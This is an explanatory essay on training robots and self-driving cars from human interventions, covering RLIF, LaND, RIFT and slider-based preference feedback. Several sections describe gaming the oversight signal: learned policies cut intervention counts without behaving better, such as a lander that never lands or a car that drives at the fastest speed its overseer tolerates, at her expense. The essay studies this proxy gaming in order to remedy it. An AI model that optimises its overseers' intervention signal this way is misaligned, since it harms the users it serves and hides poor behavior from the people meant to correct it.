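A driver may find it hard to put a price on how the car takes a curve but easy to say which of two ways she prefers. She could watch recordings of both, or try both in a simulator, and pick one. Like the two-button test, this can reveal a preference well inside the tolerated range, but each choice shows only which option she prefers, not by how much. To estimate the strength of her preferences from many such choices, the analyst has to assume how often a person with a given strength of preference picks the option she likes less. MILE makes the same kind of assumption about interventions.

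A slider can record the amount directly. For Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, people watched two robot paths and moved a slider toward the one they preferred, further for a stronger preference. In their model, without errors, the slider's position is

(reward of path 1 − reward of path 2) / β, limited to the range from −1 to 1

β is the difference in reward at which a person pushes the slider all the way to one end. The reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and height, and the algorithm has to find the weights. A plain choice rules out all the weights that would make the other path better. A slider position short of the end leaves only the weights that give exactly the right difference, so in the absence of errors it never narrows the possibilities less than a choice does.

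In simulated driving with ten features, Wilde and colleagues compared the slider with a choice between "path 1", "path 2" and "about equal". They measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. After 20 well-chosen questions, the slider scored 0.86 and the three-way choice scored 0.77.

The researchers then showed 32 people videos of a robot serving a drink, in two studies with ten questions per method. The weights learned from the slider were better at predicting people's answers to ten further questions. But when people rated the path computed to be best for them, the difference between the two methods wasn't statistically significant. Participants also found the slider slightly harder to use and no more expressive. Their answers were noisy. Based on pilot trials, the researchers assumed errors with a standard deviation of 0.35 on a scale from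 −1 to 1, compared with 0.1 in the simulations. The slider may therefore be most useful when the developer can ask only a few questions. The later method of Wang and Fitzgerald takes its comparisons from corrections, so people don't have to answer questions, but those comparisons show only which path is better, not by how much.

Slider answers also have no units. Suppose the commuter moves the slider to 0.5 to show how much she prefers taking a curve at 78 km/h to taking it at 70, and to 0.25 for 78 over 74. The first difference matters twice as much to her, but it could be worth 4 cents or 40. One choice with real money can show which. If she needs at least 40 cents to accept the curve at 70, a position of 0.5 means 40 cents, and the slider reaches its end at 80 cents. The slider can't distinguish between differences larger than that, but she starts to intervene when a difference exceeds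 $1.

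## Training a system to avoid interventions

A developer could train the car on the commuter's ratings, but ratings cost money, while every supervised drive produces an intervention log for free. Several research groups therefore train directly on interventions. A low count is then the goal of the training, so it is no longer an independent measure of the result.

RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, does this with nothing but the interventions as its reward. It uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase its total reward, and it works in rounds:

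1. The current policy controls the robot while a person watches, takes over when they want to, and hands control back.
2. The algorithm gives the step just before each intervention a reward of −1 and every other step a reward of 0.
3. It adds these steps to all the earlier ones, trains the policy on the whole collection, and starts again.

Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake late and hard. RLIF instead lowers the value of the action that led to the takeover, and then of the actions before it, so the policy learns to avoid that situation.

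### What the reward leaves undecided

A policy that never causes an intervention earns 0 at every step, which is the most any policy can earn. The commuter's car gets a total of 0 whether it takes the curve at 80 km/h, as she would, or at 70, which costs her 40 cents. More training doesn't help, because the algorithm compares policies only by their total reward, and these two are tied. RLIF's theorem limits how much she can lose in this way, but it doesn't favor the better policy.

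*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* proves this. If at least one policy avoids all interventions, RLIF amounts to training with a reward of zero among the policies that do. Only a small bonus for varied behavior, which the learning algorithm includes to encourage exploration, then separates these policies. In the commuter's car, that bonus would favor picking a different tolerable speed each time. The paper also proves that no fixed rule for choosing among these policies is right for every possible set of preferences, so the missing information has to come from another source.

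### Adding a reward for speed

The company might also want the car to get the commuter to work quickly. Suppose the company adds 0.01 to the reward for each km/h above 70 in the curve. Suppose also that each km/h above 80 bothers the commuter more than the last, so that going x km/h above 80 costs her x² cents. She steps in when her loss exceeds $1.

| Speed in the curve | Her loss | Reward from interventions | Reward for speed | Total |
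|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 km/h | $0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 km/h | $0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 85 km/h | $0.25 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 90 km/h | $1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 91 km/h | $1.21 | −1 | 0.21 | −0.79 |

The best policy takes the curve at 90 km/h, the fastest she will tolerate without intervening. At ten trips a week, this costs her $520 a year, compared with $208 at 70 km/h, and the intervention count is zero in both cases. A reward for saving energy would instead slow the car to the lowest speed she tolerates.

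The sharp cutoff exaggerates the problem. Real drivers respond more gradually, like the one in the planted-flaw example, who had a threshold of $1, a standard deviation of 40 cents, and some false alarms and misses. Her risk of imposing a penalty starts to rise well before $1, so the best speed is about 84.4 km/h, at a loss of 19 cents. If the driver is more consistent, with a standard deviation of 10 cents, the best speed rises to about 88.5 km/h and the loss to 71 cents.

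But the algorithm would have to learn this from very small differences. The first of these drivers steps in on 2.55% of curves at 80 km/h and 2.72% at 82. Distinguishing those rates takes more than 60,000 curves at each speed.

Many training methods reward speed even if nobody intends it, because a discount factor below 1 favors early success. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) used a discount factor of 0.97 at seven steps per second, so a success after two seconds kept 65% of its value and a success after six seconds kept 28%. In one of the paper's tasks, a robot arm had to fit a lid into an opening one edge first, because forcing it straight through could damage the parts.

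HIL-SERL, an earlier method the researchers ran for comparison, got the lid in every time but forced it through in 16% of test runs. Its correct insertions took an average of 2.0 seconds. The researchers' own method took 6.0 seconds and followed the order every time. It learns only small corrections to a policy copied from human demonstrations, which probably kept it close to the way people do the task. The methods differ in several ways, so the reward for speed may not explain the forced lids.

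### Why RLIF works as well as it does

In practice, RLIF often learns very good behavior. In one simulated test, Luo and colleagues trained a two-legged walker with experts of different skill. They scaled the scores so that a reference expert's score is 100. One kind of overseer stepped in when a value function rated the walker's action clearly below the expert's, and another stepped in at random. They compared RLIF with HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections.

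| Expert's own score | RLIF, value-based interventions | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| About 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |

With the weakest expert, RLIF scored about five times as high as the expert. When the same expert intervened at random, the score was only 19, so the timing of the interventions must have contained most of the useful information.

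It contained so much because a value function estimates future reward, so its estimate reflects a stumble several steps later. The value function in this test came from a policy that scored about 110, so the overseer could judge walking very well even though it could hardly walk. When Luo and colleagues used value functions from policies that scored about 60 and 10, RLIF's result with the weakest expert fell from 103 to 67 and 34, respectively.

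The overseer was also strict. It tolerated a loss of only 3% per action, which left little room for behavior that was tolerable but poor. Luo and colleagues tested different value functions but not different thresholds, so their results don't show how well RLIF performs with a more tolerant overseer.

In tests with a real robot arm, an operator stepped in whenever the policy seemed to be doing less than its best. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg into a tight hole in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds on another task, it unfolded a cloth in 19 of 20. These are impressive results from interventions alone, but both tasks are scored as pass or fail. A peg in its hole counts as a success whether the robot slid it in gently or scraped it across the board first, so the success rates don't measure the losses that RLIF's reward leaves out.

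RLIF did worse with real people. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six methods, including RLIF, which failed to learn either task within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. A method that also had a reward for completing the task failed too, so the short training time may explain RLIF's failure better than the flat reward does.

### Fewer interventions without better behavior

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* varied the intervention threshold in a spacecraft-landing game. A successful landing scores at least 200 points, and the simulated overseers tolerated a loss of 1, 3 or 5 points from a single action. RLIF did well with the strictest overseer and worse as the tolerance increased.

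Another overseer stepped in only when the craft was descending too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid these interventions by staying away from the ground. This reduced the intervention count, but the policy was useless because the craft never landed. In a running task where interventions were again based on a value function, RLIF produced a runner that bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

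This is the closest measured case to the commuter's problem, but no people took part. A craft that never lands is also a much cruder failure than an unpleasant curve. A direct test would record interventions and comfort ratings before and after training, to see whether interventions fell while ratings stayed the same. Neither this study nor the one by Luo and colleagues collected ratings.

In the later Porsche study, satisfaction did improve as interventions fell, but that car learned from the drivers' corrections. A correction contains more information than a penalty. If a driver presses the gas pedal in a curve, the car can learn that she wants to go faster, and roughly how much faster.

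### From LaND to takeover penalties

Training on interventions is older than RLIF. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) taught a small wheeled robot to drive on sidewalks. A person followed it and switched off its autonomy if it hit something or drove into the street or a driveway. The data covered 17.4 km and contained 1,926 disengagements. A neural network trained on this data predicted whether a planned series of steering commands would lead to a disengagement, and the robot chose the commands with the lowest predicted risk.

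On 2.3 km of new sidewalks, the robot averaged 87.5 meters between disengagements, compared with 13.4 for behavioral cloning. A reinforcement learning method that used the same rewards as RLIF, −1 for a disengagement and 0 otherwise, averaged only 2.0 meters on the same data. Performance therefore depends heavily on the learning algorithm, even when the reward is the same.

Kahn and colleagues scored the robot only on the measure it was trained to improve. The person switched it off for three kinds of fault. Weaving from side to side within the sidewalk was not one of them, so a robot that did this would have scored as well as one that drove straight. The robot could not have improved its score by standing still, because the policy controlled only the steering.

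In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023) explicitly aimed to reduce the human's workload as well as do the task well. Their system learns by copying past behavior, giving more weight to people's corrections and less to what the robot did just before them. It treats all the robot's other actions as acceptable, whether the person liked them or barely tolerated them.

In another variation, the robot requests help. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, trained a function to predict when a person would want to intervene, and the robot hands over control when the prediction passes a cutoff. People then don't have to watch all the time, but the intervention count also depends on the cutoff, and a robot that requests help less often may only have become worse at detecting when it needs help.

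**Penalties combined with a task reward.** Most of the newer methods also reward the robot for completing its task, including *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) and *OHP-RL* (2026). *OHP-RL* treats interventions as preferences and learns in which situations they should influence the policy. *UniIntervene* (2026) subtracts a penalty for human interventions from the task reward.

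Iavorskaia and colleagues keep the penalty for interventions small. A success earns 10 points and a failure loses 2. The step just before an intervention loses 0.05 points, and the two steps before that lose 0.03 and 0.018. Only the first two interventions in a run count, so a run can lose at most about 0.2 points this way, or 2% of the reward for success. Even so, on an easy peg task, the method reached 100% success in 8 minutes with the penalty and was still at 92% after 30 minutes without it.

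The timing of a penalty also matters. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, tested two timings in a whiteboard-erasing task. The robot succeeded in 65% of attempts when the penalty came after the person had adjusted to the robot's position, and in 50% when it came at the start of the takeover. With the earlier penalty, the person's first adjusting movements counted as part of the recovery, so the robot learned from them too.

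A developer can also penalize interventions by accident. In one test, *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* gave no penalty but treated each intervention as the end of the run, after which the policy could receive no more reward. The policy still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed.

Teegavarapu and colleagues do the opposite and give the robot a bonus for the person's corrective actions, to encourage it to explore in that direction. This could teach the robot to get into trouble to collect the bonus. They prevent this with a second value estimate that leaves the bonus out, so the actions before the takeover gain nothing from it. On real robots, the method had success rates 10% to 50% higher than the alternatives, with almost 30% less human effort.

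A task reward solves the problem of the spacecraft that never lands. It doesn't show how the commuter's car should take a curve, because she gets to work whether it takes the curve at 70, 80 or 90 km/h, and a discount factor only favors the fastest of these speeds.

### Training on more than the count

The most direct remedy is to give the car a graded reward within the tolerated range. The developer estimates the commuter's loss from sampled ratings or comparisons and subtracts it from the reward. If the speed bonus is 1 cent per km/h, the best speed in the curve drops from 90 to 80.5 km/h, where she loses a quarter of a cent. The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. If it is only half her true loss, the best speed is 81 km/h and she loses 1 cent.

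An estimate can be badly wrong for behavior that nobody has rated, and training may lead the car to that behavior if the estimate makes it look good. The developer should therefore collect new ratings after each round of training and keep the penalty for interventions as a safeguard.

A remedy that doesn't need ratings is to keep the policy close to one that already contains some of the user's preferences. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* proposes RIFT, which penalizes both interventions and departures from an earlier policy, such as one copied from demonstrations. In one set of landing tests, RIFT succeeded 99% of the time and RLIF 62%. When the overseer reacted 32 steps late, RIFT stayed at 99% while RLIF fell to 1%.

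However, RIFT depends on the earlier policy it starts from. The researchers also tried starting from a policy that had learned only from interventions. That policy landed successfully almost half the time, and RIFT barely improved it. A policy copied from the commuter's own driving would keep the car near 80 km/h, but one copied from the old software might keep it at 70, since she never steps in at that speed.

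The developer should also test the trained car on something that played no part in the training, such as ratings of randomly chosen trips. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) reports separate measures for robot training and its outcome: the share of steps under human control during training, and the success rate of the finished policy. The definition of success has to be strict enough. On the lid task of Iavorskaia and colleagues, HIL-SERL scored 100% if any inserted lid counted as a success, and 84% if the order mattered.

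Finally, the test should include drivers who did not train the car. The car has adapted to the thresholds of the drivers who trained it, and those drivers may have become used to the car. Suppose it now takes the curve at 90 km/h, which is just within their $1 threshold. If new drivers' thresholds are spread evenly between 50 cents and $1.50, half of the new drivers will step in at every such curve.

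New drivers who all have a threshold of $1 would not intervene either, so the developer should also lower their threshold. Paying them 75 cents for each intervention in a simulator would lower it to 25 cents. If they share the commuter's preferences, they would then correct the car that takes the curve at 90 but not the one that takes it at 80.5.
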